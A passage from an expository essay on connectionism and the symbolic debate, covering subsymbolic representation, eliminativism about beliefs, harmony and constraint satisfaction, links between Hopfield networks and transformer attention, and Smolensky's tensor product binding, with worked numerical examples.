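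His claim about internal structure is also too strong. He says that a network would fail if someone exchanged its patterns for elephant and dog, and that adjusting the weights to compensate would interfere with all the other patterns. Suppose the pattern for elephant is (1, 1, 0) and the pattern for dog is (0, 1, 1). If we swap the first and third units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, elephant now produces (0, 1, 1) and dog produces (1, 1, 0). Every other pattern changes in the same way, and the network's outputs stay the same. A pattern's meaning therefore depends on how it relates to the weights and the other patterns, not on its shape alone.

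This brings networks closer to the defence of symbolic programs that Chalmers finds most promising, which is that a token gets its meaning from its interactions with other tokens. He objects that if the interactions supply the meaning, it makes more sense to attribute it to them than to any single token. Networks still differ from symbolic programs, because a programmer can swap two LISP symbols and leave the rest alone, whereas the network had to change all its patterns together.

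### Programs also run on bits

Every symbolic program runs on a machine that manipulates bits, and a single bit in the code for ELEPHANT means nothing. LISP programs therefore also seem to be subsymbolic by Chalmers's definition.

Chalmers replies that the bits encoding the symbol ELEPHANT always move together and that any other string of bits would have worked as well. The bits only implement the computation over symbols. In a network, each active unit has its own effects on other units, so changing which units are active changes what the representation does.

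The reply works for LISP, but bits do not always act as a block. In the ASCII character code, A is 01000001 and a is 01100001, and the same bit distinguishes the two cases of every other letter. A program can therefore change a letter's case by flipping one bit. Chalmers could say that this bit is a small symbol meaning "lower case". But Smolensky's units also have small meanings of their own, so the fact that parts have separate effects does not by itself distinguish his networks from this program.

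Chalmers adds a more important condition, that a model is truly subsymbolic only if we cannot redescribe it as a computation over symbols at a higher level. This is close to Smolensky's hypothesis (8c), that a complete and precise description in terms of concepts is not generally tractable. If a network's patterns followed a symbolic program exactly, the network would be symbolic in Chalmers's sense no matter how many units each pattern covered. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether a network is subsymbolic.

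The answer also depends on what counts as a redescription. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, point out that if nothing constrains the mapping between a logic and a neural network, every network trivially represents every body of knowledge in any logic. They therefore require that the mapping fit the data the network learns from, so that the logical symbols correspond to concepts in those data.

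More recently, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers used the split to separate two claims that Fodor had combined. The first is that thoughts have a sentence-like structure, so that a representation of Biden can combine with a representation of being president. The second is that thinking is computation over the parts of that structure. Chalmers accepts the first claim but denies the second. He suggests that language models may also combine structured representations with subsymbolic computation. A model can represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of vectors, one for each word. The parts are then distinct, but each vector is a distributed pattern, and the computation runs over its entries.

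If Chalmers is right, classicists cannot call such a model an implementation of a symbol system, since its computation does not follow a symbolic algorithm at any level. His evidence is that deep learning succeeds where the symbolic programs people have written have not. But a trained network could still carry out, on some tasks, a symbolic procedure that nobody has written. Researchers can only find out whether it does by examining its internal workings.

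### A network that stores propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a more drastic conclusion from the gap between units and meanings. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argued that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, people have no beliefs.

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes to something that can be true or false, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and his co-authors hold that common sense is committed to propositional modularity, the view that these attitudes are functionally discrete states that have meaning and that cause behaviour and other attitudes. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain, lose or use one without the others. For example, Henry may forget during a nap that the keys are in the refrigerator, and forget nothing else. Inspector Clouseau believes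 that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. If he hears that the butler spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train, and infers that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

Older models of memory fit this picture. In one kind, each remembered proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so a modeller can delete one proposition's node without changing the rest. A search through the network also activates only some of the nodes.

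Ramsey and colleagues built Network A with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They used backpropagation to train it on 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur", each coded as a pattern over the input units, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has only 68 weights, and many of them take part in every answer. The network therefore stores many pieces of knowledge in the same set of weights, which is called superpositional storage. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

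They trained Network B in the same way on the 16 propositions and one more. The two networks differed in many places, but no part of B held the extra proposition. Other networks that store the information that dogs have fur would differ just as much, and they could find nothing in connectionist terms that all these networks have in common. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that supports generalisations about what they will infer and do.

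The conclusion is conditional, and it covers only models that spread information widely over their weights, have hidden units with no natural interpretation as symbols, and are intended as theories of cognition, not of how the brain implements it. Ramsey and his co-authors offer no argument that such models are correct. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the conditional as a further reason to reject connectionism. When critics objected that the networks were tiny and that Henry can learn where the keys are without massive retraining, they answered that these would be reasons to doubt the models, not the conditional. They also pointed out that Network A could generalise. After learning that dogs have legs, it correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on.

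Even if the models are correct, concluding that there are no beliefs requires the same kind of judgement that Stich made about symbols. One has to decide whether beliefs are more like caloric, which doesn't exist, or more like Ptolemy's planets, which exist but which he described wrongly.

### Whether shared weights rule out separate beliefs

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, so is every other representation they encode. They present a network as a counterexample.

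We can show that the assumption is false with a simpler network than theirs. It has four input units and one output unit, which computes the dot product of the input and the four weights. An output of 1 means "true", −1 means "false", and 0 means neither. To store a proposition, we divide its input pattern by 4, reverse the sign if the proposition is false, and add the result to the weights.

| Proposition | Input pattern | Taught as | Contribution to the weights |
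|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1, 1, 1) | true | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Q | (1, −1, 1, −1) | false | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
| R | (1, 1, −1, −1) | true | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
| Total | | | (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25) |

The total gives 1 for P, −1 for Q and 1 for R. When the input is P, the network uses all four weights, but P's contribution produces the whole output, and those of Q and R each produce 0. The network can also lose R alone, as Henry forgot about the keys. Subtracting R's contribution changes every weight, leaving (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), but the network still gives 1 for P and −1 for Q, and now gives 0 for R.

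This works because the three patterns are at right angles. A new proposition with the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) overlaps with all of them, so P contributes 0.5 to the output, Q −0.5 and R 0.5. The network leans towards "true" as a result of all three stored propositions. This overlap also explains how a network can accept "Cats have legs" without having been trained on it. A network that generalises through overlap must therefore use many stored propositions at once, but as long as their effects add up, we can say how much each one contributed.

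Hidden units with a non-linear rule remove that possibility, because the effect of one stored proposition then depends on the others. The four-weight example shows that superpositional storage alone does not exclude discrete beliefs, but it does not show that Network A has them, because Network A has such hidden units and overlapping inputs. Ramsey made a similar reply to Forster and Saidel, arguing that the causally discrete features of their model were not truly distributed.

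Andy Clark thought that Ramsey and his co-authors had described the networks at too low a level. Researchers can use cluster analysis to group the hidden-layer patterns that a network produces for many inputs by similarity. Two networks whose weights look unrelated may sort their inputs into the same groups, and psychologists could then generalise about networks with that grouping. This answers the claim that such networks have nothing in common. It answers the Clouseau case less well, because a cluster shows which inputs the network treats alike but not which stored belief led to a conclusion.

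Smolensky made his own case for belief in a 1995 paper on the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology, the predicates fit for use in its laws. The four-weight network suggests what such a predicate could look like. Its output for P is closer to "true" than to "false" whenever its weights add up to more than 0. The weights (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25) and (3, −1, 0, −1) have little in common when compared one by one, but both meet this condition. "Believes that P" would then refer to a simple property of the weights taken together. With hidden units the condition becomes more complicated, but it is still a condition on the weights. Ramsey and colleagues could still object that a condition on all the weights describes how the network would respond to P, whereas we ordinarily also think of a belief as a separate state that can be active or idle.

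### Propositions in language models

Language models store a great many facts in shared weights, so the same question arises for them. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered single facts in a GPT model, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They added the product of two vectors to the weights of one layer, a larger version of adding one row of the table above. This suggests that some facts are separable in practice, although a method for changing a fact does not necessarily show where the model originally stored it.

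Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. They would apply it to the argument, which some critics would make, that a model trained to predict the next word only predicts words and so has no propositions to look for.

Much research on the insides of these models looks for "features". Chalmers objected in 2025, as Williams and colleagues report, that this word hides differences between kinds of content. A state might represent an object, a property, a relation or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers proposed a programme of propositional interpretability, which would explain a model's behaviour by the propositions it represents and its attitudes to them. Its central challenge is what he calls thought logging, which means keeping a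 running record of a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A list of active concepts would not be enough, since "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog.

Williams and his co-authors stress that the proposition and the attitude must also be treated separately. Believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, though the proposition is the same. Most of the evidence so far concerns something like belief. Several groups trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and one group described the result as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised poorly, and argued that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the model uses it to produce suitable behaviour.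 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better data sets and intervened on the activations to test whether the model's outputs depended on them.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a belief-like representation should be accurate, be coherent across logically related statements, take the same form across subjects, and be used by the model. A state can meet these four criteria to varying degrees. Bürger and colleagues' results on negated sentences show why the coherence criterion is hard to meet.

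A direction that tracks truth cannot represent any particular proposition, because it is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". At most it marks that the model takes something to be true, and some other state has to specify what. Williams and colleagues list how models build representations of propositions from representations of objects and properties as an open question. The whole proposition may not have a vector of its own. If a model marks the cup and the coffee with matching vectors, as Feng and Steinhardt found on some tasks, the information that the coffee is in the cup is spread over two positions in the text, and a search for a single direction representing it would fail.

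## Computation as constraint satisfaction

Chalmers's definition places subsymbolic computation among units below the level of meaningful patterns, but leaves open what kind of computation it is. Smolensky proposed that each connection in a network sets a condition on two units, and that the network computes by moving towards a state that meets these often conflicting conditions as well as possible. He calls the conditions soft constraints. A positive weight favours states in which the two units agree, a negative weight favours states in which they disagree, and the size of the weight determines how much the condition counts.

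### Harmony

Suppose every unit is either on (+1) or off (−1), and the weight between any two units is the same in both directions. The harmony of a state is

H = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ,

where *a* stands for activation, *w* for weight, and the sum counts each pair of units once. A pair adds its weight to H if the units agree and subtracts it if they disagree. Energy is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The physicist John Hopfield used the word "energy" because the sum has the same form as the energy of a magnetic material. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter of the 1986 volumes, call it goodness of fit.

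A network of three units can model an early morning. Unit 1 stands for today being a holiday, unit 2 for the neighbours being at home, and unit 3 for their lights being on. People are usually at home on holidays, so w₁₂ = 3. People at home usually have their lights on, so w₂₃ = 2. But people sleep late on holidays, so w₁₃ = −1. We know today is a holiday, so we clamp (fix) unit 1 at +1. Units 2 and 3 start at −1. We then update one unit at a time, setting it to +1 if its total weighted input is positive and −1 if it is negative.

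| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Unit 2 receives 3 − 2 = 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 |
| Unit 3 receives 2 − 1 = 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |

The network stops with all three units on. This state breaks the constraint between the holiday and the lights, but the other two constraints outweigh it.

Now we learn that there is a power cut. Unit 4 represents the power cut and is clamped at +1, with w₃₄ = −4. Unit 3 receives 2 − 1 − 4 = −3 and turns off, which withdraws the conclusion about the lights and raises the harmony from 0 to 6. Unit 2 still receives a positive input, 3 − 2 = 1, and stays on, so the conclusion about the neighbours is unchanged.

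Inference from soft constraints is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can overturn an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Smolensky traces the difference to the constraints. A hard rule has consequences whatever other rules there are, but other constraints can always override a soft one, so only the whole set of soft constraints has consequences.

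### Why harmony never falls

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, showed why this procedure always comes to rest. Every term of H that involves a given unit contains that unit's activation, so together those terms equal the activation times the unit's total input. If the unit changes, H therefore changes by

ΔH = (new activation − old activation) × total input.

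A positive input can only move the unit up and a negative input can only move it down, so this product is never negative. When unit 2 turned on, the product was 2 × 1 = 2, as in the table. Each change raises H, and H can't keep rising forever because the network has finitely many states.

The argument that the network settles requires units to update one at a time and weights to be symmetric. If two units with a positive weight between them start in opposite states and update at the same moment, each takes the other's old state, and they keep swapping. If unit A has a positive weight from B while B has a negative weight from A, then A keeps changing to match B and B keeps changing to differ from A. Hopfield tried random asymmetric weights in networks of 30 units and found that most still settled, though some entered a simple cycle and others wandered within a small region of state space.

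Hopfield wanted such a network to work as a memory, in which a network that starts near a stable state moves the rest of the way to it. For example, the system should recover a full reference to a physics article from one author's name and the year. To store a pattern, he raised the weights between units that had the same value in it and lowered the weights between units that had different values. With five random patterns in 30 units, about 85% of random starting points led to a stored pattern or its mirror image, and about 10% led to stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall broke down once the number of patterns passed about 15% of the number of units.

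### Temperature

The procedure raises harmony, but it may stop at a local maximum. Suppose, for the first three units, that we know only that the neighbours' lights are on. We clamp unit 3 at +1 and start units 1 and 2 at −1, where H is 2. Unit 2 receives −3 + 2 = −1 and stays off. Unit 1 receives −3 − 1 = −4 and also stays off. The network remains at a harmony of 2, although turning both units on would give 4.

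Boltzmann machines, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed with David Ackley, and Smolensky's harmony theory solve this by making the units partly random. A unit turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*/*T*)), where *x* is its total input and *T* is the computational temperature. When *T* is high, the unit turns on about half the time whatever its input, and when *T* is near 0, it follows the old rule. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, shows that the probability of a state is then proportional to e^(H/*T*), the law relating energy to probability in physics. For the four states possible with the lights on, this gives the following probabilities.

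| Unit 1 (holiday) | Unit 2 (at home) | Harmony | *T* = 4 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4 | 49% | 87% | 98% |
| off | off | 2 | 29% | 12% | 2% |
| off | on | 0 | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| on | off | −6 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At *T* = 4, unit 2 turns on against its input 38% of the time, which lets the network leave the state where it was stuck. At *T* = 0.5, the unit turns on only 2% of the time. The network should therefore start at a high temperature and cool slowly. If it cools slowly enough, it ends in a state of maximal harmony.

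A network can learn its weights from experience. In Smolensky's procedure, the network slightly strengthens a stored pattern whenever the pattern matches an example from the environment. From time to time, it also runs without input and weakens the patterns that match the states it produces. A pattern's strength stops changing when the pattern matches examples and generated states equally often, so the trained network produces each state about as often as the environment does.

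### A network that answers questions about a circuit

Smolensky and Mary Riley built a network that models an electrical circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. A typical question is what happens to the current and the voltages if the second resistance increases while the first resistance and the battery stay the same. Seven quantities can each go up, go down or stay the same, and the network encodes each quantity with two feature units, for a total of 14.

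A second set of units, the knowledge atoms, stores the combinations of changes that physics allows. Five equations govern the circuit, and each relates three quantities. In one of them, the total resistance is the sum of the other two. Each of those two can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives nine cases. In seven of them, the direction of change in the total is fixed. In the other two, one resistance rises and the other falls, so the total can rise, fall or stay the same. That makes 7 + 6 = 13 allowed combinations for each equation, and 65 atoms in all.

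An active atom adds to the harmony the share of its connections that match the feature units, minus the share that don't, minus 0.75. A perfect match adds 0.25. A single mismatch among six connections gives 4/6 − 0.75, which is less than 0, so the harmony is higher when that atom is inactive. A state can match at most one atom for each of the five equations, so no state has a harmony above 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. Only the correct answer to a well-posed question reaches that maximum, so the network, given unlimited time, always answers as if it were obeying Ohm's law. In one set of runs of limited length, it answered the question above correctly 28 times out of 30.

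Suppose someone asks an impossible question, in which the current and the first resistance both rise but the voltage across that resistor falls. This contradicts Ohm's law, and classical logic lets us derive anything from a contradiction. The network cannot match any atom for that equation, but it settles on an answer that satisfies the other four, for a harmony of 1.00. Smolensky summarizes this by saying that the network violates Ohm's law only when it has to. The law describes the network's competence, which is what it does under ideal conditions, while the soft constraints also explain its performance.

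The units change hundreds of times before the network reaches an answer, and Smolensky calls each change a microdecision. At certain points a whole part of the network settles into part of the solution, for instance that the current has fallen. These macrodecisions occur in essentially the same order as they would in a symbolic program that applies rules to its earlier conclusions: the total resistance rises, so the current falls, so the voltage across the first resistor falls.

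### Rooms without a unit for the room

The 1986 chapter on schemata applies the same mathematics to everyday knowledge. In the psychology of the time, a schema was a stored package of knowledge about a kind of thing, with slots to fill in and default values for any left empty. A kitchen schema would have a slot for size, with "small" as the default.

Rumelhart and colleagues asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms and to say which of 40 descriptors, such as "ceiling", "oven" and "very small", applied to each. They calculated the weights directly from the resulting 80 descriptions. The weight between the units for two descriptors is the natural logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that both descriptors apply times the probability that neither does. The denominator is the probability that only the first applies times the probability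 that only the second does. If both descriptors apply to 30% of the rooms, neither applies to 50%, and each applies alone to 10%, the ratio is 0.15/0.01 and the weight is about 2.7. Unrelated descriptors get a weight of 0.

The researchers then clamped "ceiling" and one other descriptor and let the network settle. When the other descriptor was "oven", the network turned on the units for a coffee cup, a sink, a refrigerator and a small room, and ended up with a standard kitchen. Forty on-off units have about a trillion possible states, but from such starting points the network reached only five, one for each kind of room. A bathroom is a peak of harmony rather than a single unit, and the states around that peak, such as a bathroom without a bathtub, have slightly lower harmony.

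These peaks serve many of the functions of schemas, and handle some cases that schemas handled badly. The default size of a room changes with what else is in it. With "bed" and "sofa" both clamped, the network produced a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, a type of room that nobody had stored. The peaks also contain smaller groups of features that go together, such as a window and drapes. The standard office has neither, and adding both lowers harmony only slightly, whereas adding just one lowers it more. Rumelhart and colleagues conclude that "schemata are not things". The network stores only weights, which produce a schema in response to an input.

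They acknowledged that they had adjusted some of the data to bring out certain points, and that the units stand for ordinary concepts such as ovens and televisions. They say that in a more realistic model, a television would itself be a pattern. The model therefore shows how a kind of room can be represented without a unit of its own, but it does not show that concepts at every level break down into finer features.

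### Whether settling is a different kind of computation

Smolensky takes these models to show that inference need not consist of applying rules. The room network has no rule that kitchens have sinks, and nothing in it corresponds to the moment when such a rule fires. In his account of conscious rule following, by contrast, we can point to the stored rule and to the time when the person recalls it. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, predicts from that account that a pianist, who learns to read several notes at once, might be able to apply several musical "rules" at once.

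One general objection is that any computation can be recast as optimisation. Take Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine, which writes P whenever it finds P&Q. We can give every possible history of the tape a score of 0, subtract 1 for each place where it departs from the machine's rule, and say that the machine maximises the score. This description is true, but we learn nothing new from it. A second objection is that a constraint network can implement a symbolic program. A unit with activations of 0 and 1, weights of 2 from each of two inputs and a threshold of 3 is on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". Other units can compute "not", and networks built from such units can carry out any logical operation that a digital circuit can.

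The other objection is that a computer can simulate the settling step by step. Smolensky responds with his argument about what the symbols in such a simulation would mean. He also claims that continuous mathematics gives the most powerful analysis of his networks, and discrete mathematics the most powerful analysis of symbolic programs. He says the binary units in many models are a convenience. H is linear in any single activation when the others are fixed, so restricting the units to two values still leaves the best states available. *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) is more conciliatory, saying that a large system can look parallel or serial depending on how finely we analyse it, and that networks still have to search for good solutions, as symbolic programs do.

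The circuit model is also weaker evidence than it seems. Its designers worked out the 65 atoms from the five equations, so the network contains Ohm's law as a list of the cases the law allows. A critic could fairly call this a rule written out as a table.

Even so, the two descriptions make different predictions about errors. The score we gave the tape machine ranks its malfunctions by counting them, and there is no reason to expect real malfunctions to follow that ranking. We can use harmony to predict which wrong answer the network is most likely to give when time is short, which law it will break when the question is inconsistent, and roughly how often each will happen. If we fit a harmony function to people's correct answers and it also ranks their mistakes correctly, the soft constraints explain something the hard rules leave out. That would be evidence for constraint satisfaction as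 a theory of the mind, whatever machine implements it.

Softness would not be evidence against symbols as such, because symbolic programs can be soft too. John McCarthy, who criticised Smolensky in 1988, had published a nonmonotonic logic in 1980, and John Anderson's models of memory gave their rules numerical strengths. Smolensky answers that these programs need extra machinery for each kind of softness, whereas a network gets them all from one principle. This argument from simplicity has some force, but although the principle is simple, a realistic network would have a very large number of separate weights, which a fair comparison ought to count.

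In the terms of the last section, the room network responds only to non-semantic properties, and its states are not structured expressions.

### Harmony for symbol structures

Harmony can also rank the kind of structures that classicists care about. In Smolensky's later architecture, the activity pattern for a sentence is a sum of vectors, one for each constituent. Each term of H multiplies two activations, so the harmony of the sum splits exactly into one contribution from each constituent and one from each pair of constituents, even if the units are non-linear. The law that ranks structures can therefore be stated exactly in terms of symbols, which is more than one would expect from claim (8c). The search for the best structure still runs among the units, and it can settle on a blend that corresponds to no structure.

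*Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) made this into a theory of language in which the well-formedness of a sentence is its harmony. Soft constraints can also reproduce a hard grammar. For example, a grammar might have the single rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, with the contents of the phrases ignored. Each node of the tree lowers harmony by 1 for every link it ought to have, and each permitted link raises it by 2. The sentence node ought to have two links and each phrase one, which lowers harmony by 4, and the two permitted links raise it by 4, for a total of 0. If a second noun phrase stands where the verb phrase should be, only one link is permitted and the harmony is −2, so only grammatical trees reach 0. *Tensor Representations and Harmony Theory* (Gourley, 1995), a critical analysis of this work, describes the work's aim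 as a neural explanation of productivity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only symbols could explain.

Optimality Theory ranks constraints instead of giving them numerical weights. The German word *Rad* ("wheel") is pronounced with a final *t*, although its plural, *Räder*, has a *d*. One constraint penalizes voiced consonants such as *d* at the end of a syllable, and another penalizes changes to a word's stored sounds. The first constraint ranks higher in German, so the stored *d* becomes *t*. The second ranks higher in English, so "bad" keeps its *d*.

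A ranking differs from a set of weights when violations add up. Suppose the stronger constraint has a weight of 3 and the weaker a weight of 2, and a speaker must break either the stronger once or the weaker twice. With weights, breaking the stronger constraint is better, because the total penalty is 3 rather than 4. With a ranking, no number of violations of the weaker constraint outweighs one violation of the stronger. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 behave like a ranking as long as a word breaks no constraint more than nine times, so a ranking is an extreme case of weighting, much as Ohm's law was an extreme case of the circuit network's soft constraints.

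Such a grammar compares candidate pronunciations and picks the best one, rather than applying a rule that rewrites *d* as *t*. But the constraints refer to syllables and their parts, so they respond to structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of a classical process. Linguists also use the theory without assuming any network underneath it. Its success in describing languages supports the idea that grammar is a matter of optimisation, but is little evidence about whether the optimising happens among subsymbols.

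### What carries over to transformers

A transformer passes its input once through a fixed number of layers instead of settling into a state. Its weights are not symmetric, and no quantity like harmony has to rise from layer to layer. Its last step does have the same form as e^(H/*T*). The model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities proportional to e^(score/*T*), where *T* is still called temperature and can be set by the user. But this step chooses a single token, while a settling network chooses among whole states and can revise any part of one. A standard language model cannot revise a token it has written, and later text cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. If the model has written that the lights are on and the text then mentions a power cut, the power cut can affect only what the model computes from that point on.

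Attention has a closer link to Hopfield's memory. When patterns are stored his way, harmony is half the sum of the squared dot products between the current state and each stored pattern, apart from a constant. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2016 that replacing the square with a steeper function lets a network store many more patterns. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used an exponential function and continuous activations, and found that one update of the resulting network is the central calculation in attention. The network takes the dot product of the current state with each stored pattern, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and moves to the weighted average of the patterns.

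For example, let the stored patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the current state (0.8, 0.6), and the steepness 5. The dot products are 0.8 and 0.6, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the new state is (0.73, 0.27). A second update gives (0.91, 0.09) and a third gives (0.98, 0.02), which is close to the first pattern. A transformer stops after one update, with a mixture of the two patterns. In attention, the stored patterns also come from the input text, and the model usually averages a second set of vectors instead of the ones it compared. The equivalence therefore covers one step inside a layer and implies nothing about the model as a whole. It does show how a graded process can come close to a discrete one. With a steepness of 50, the first update already gives the first pattern a weight above 0.9999, and attention then works almost exactly like a program fetching one item from memory.

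Some researchers have brought settling back. In 2025 Alexi Gladstone and colleagues trained transformers that take a context and a candidate continuation and return an energy, a number that is low if the two fit. To make a prediction, the system starts from a random candidate and changes it in small steps that lower the energy, taking more steps when it needs a better answer. The group reported that these models improved faster than ordinary transformers as data and computation increased, but the models they tested were much smaller than commercial ones, and each training step takes considerably more computation. The search is very like Smolensky's, but in his networks each constraint was one weight between two units. Here an entire transformer computes the energy, and we can't identify the constraints by looking at its weights.

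## Symbol structures encoded as sums of vector products

Harmony can rank sentences only if a network can represent a sentence as an activity pattern. Adding up the patterns for the words loses their order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same total. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proposes a general solution that treats a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words, and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each filler and each role has a vector. The network multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the products.

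### Two letters on four units

The strings AB and BA show how this works. Let the filler vectors be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the role vectors be (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), for the first position and (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71), for the second. The tensor product of a filler and a role consists of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. Here that gives four numbers, which are the activations of four units.

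| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in first position | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| B in second position | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| **AB (sum)** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| B in first position | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A in second position | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| **BA (sum)** | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every unit is active in both strings, and no unit stands for a letter in a position. We can recover the first letter of AB by unbinding, which means taking the dot product of each pair of units with the first role vector. Units 1 and 2 give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and units 3 and 4 give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The result, (1, 0), is the vector for A. Unbinding with the second role vector gives (0, 1), the vector for B.

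The letters in this example are still local, since units 1 and 2 respond only to A and units 3 and 4 only to B. If the fillers are also spread out, every unit responds to both letters. With A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.8, −0.6), for example, the pattern for AB is (0.99, −0.14, 0.14, 0.99), and unbinding the first position still gives (0.6, 0.8). If the fillers and the roles are both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit stands for one letter in one position, so Smolensky's method includes local codes as a special case.

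Role vectors that are not at right angles still allow exact unbinding if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but we then have to read the fillers out with a slightly different set of vectors. If there are more roles than entries in a role vector, the fillers begin to interfere. Suppose we add a third position with the role vector (1, 0) and read each position with its own role vector. For ABB, each reading is still closest to the correct letter. For AAB, the third position reads as (1.41, 1), which is closer to A than to the correct letter, B. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, an earlier version of the work, calls this graceful saturation because the code degrades gradually as structures grow.

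A filler can also be the pattern for a whole phrase, which is how the method represents trees. But with role vectors of two entries, each further level of nesting doubles the number of units.

### Whether constituents that are not tokened can cause anything

Fodor and McLaughlin directed much of their 1990 paper against this scheme. When a machine writes "A&B" on a tape, it tokens A, meaning it produces an actual instance of the symbol, which can then trigger rules. The network that represents AB does not token A. It has four activations, and the pattern for A in first position, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), is not among its states. The activations are the sum of that pattern and another one, but they are also the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.29, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71), and of infinitely many other pairs. Fodor and McLaughlin call such constituents imaginary and argue that imaginary constituents cannot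 cause anything. If so, the constituents can't explain why the network treats related structures alike.

The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose a later unit has weights of 0.71 from units 1 and 2 and none from the others. Its total input is 1 for AB and 0 for BA. That total is always the sum of what the unit would receive from each constituent alone, so we can calculate exactly how much A in first position contributed. The network's weights respond to this decomposition, which also distinguishes it from the endless alternatives. If the unit is non-linear, only its input can be divided this way, not its output.

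Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, makes two replies. He argues first that classical constituents have no causal powers of their own either. An A on a tape does nothing unless the machine has a procedure that reads it, so a connectionist can likewise assume suitable weights. Second, he argues that the constituents of a tensor product do have effects, because they determine the mathematical properties of the complex pattern, which shape what the network does. Fodor and McLaughlin could accept this and still object that A acts only while the pattern is being built and is gone by the time the network uses it.

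Smolensky's own reply conceded more about causes, since in his later architecture only activations and weights take part in the steps of processing. In 1994 he also made the same complaint against classical theory, writing that it "gets systematicity by assuming it", since being systematic is part of what it means to be a symbol system. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because the classicists had at least outlined an account with their algorithms that operate on constituents. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was not persuaded by Smolensky. He took Smolensky's position to be that activity vectors encode classical trees, and he denied that trees could explain anything without causing anything.

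### Compositionality without concatenation

Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that this dispute conflates two kinds of compositionality. A scheme has concatenative compositionality if the parts of its expressions are classical constituents. It has functional compositionality if there are general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole. Kurt Gödel's numbering of logical formulas has only functional compositionality. If A has the number 1 and B the number 2, we can encode AB as 2¹ × 3² = 18 and BA as 2² × 3¹ = 12. Factoring 18 recovers the letters and their order, although no part of 18 is the code for A. Tensor products are also functionally compositional.

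The four-unit code shows that a network can use such structure without first recovering the letters. Classicists can ask whether this is possible because, if the network always had to recover the letters first, the vectors would only be an unusual way of storing a classical expression. The patterns for AB and BA differ only in the signs of units 2 and 4, and flipping those two signs reverses any two-letter string in one step, whatever the vectors for the letters. The operation responds to structure, since it swaps the contents of the two positions, but the network never produces the vector for either letter.

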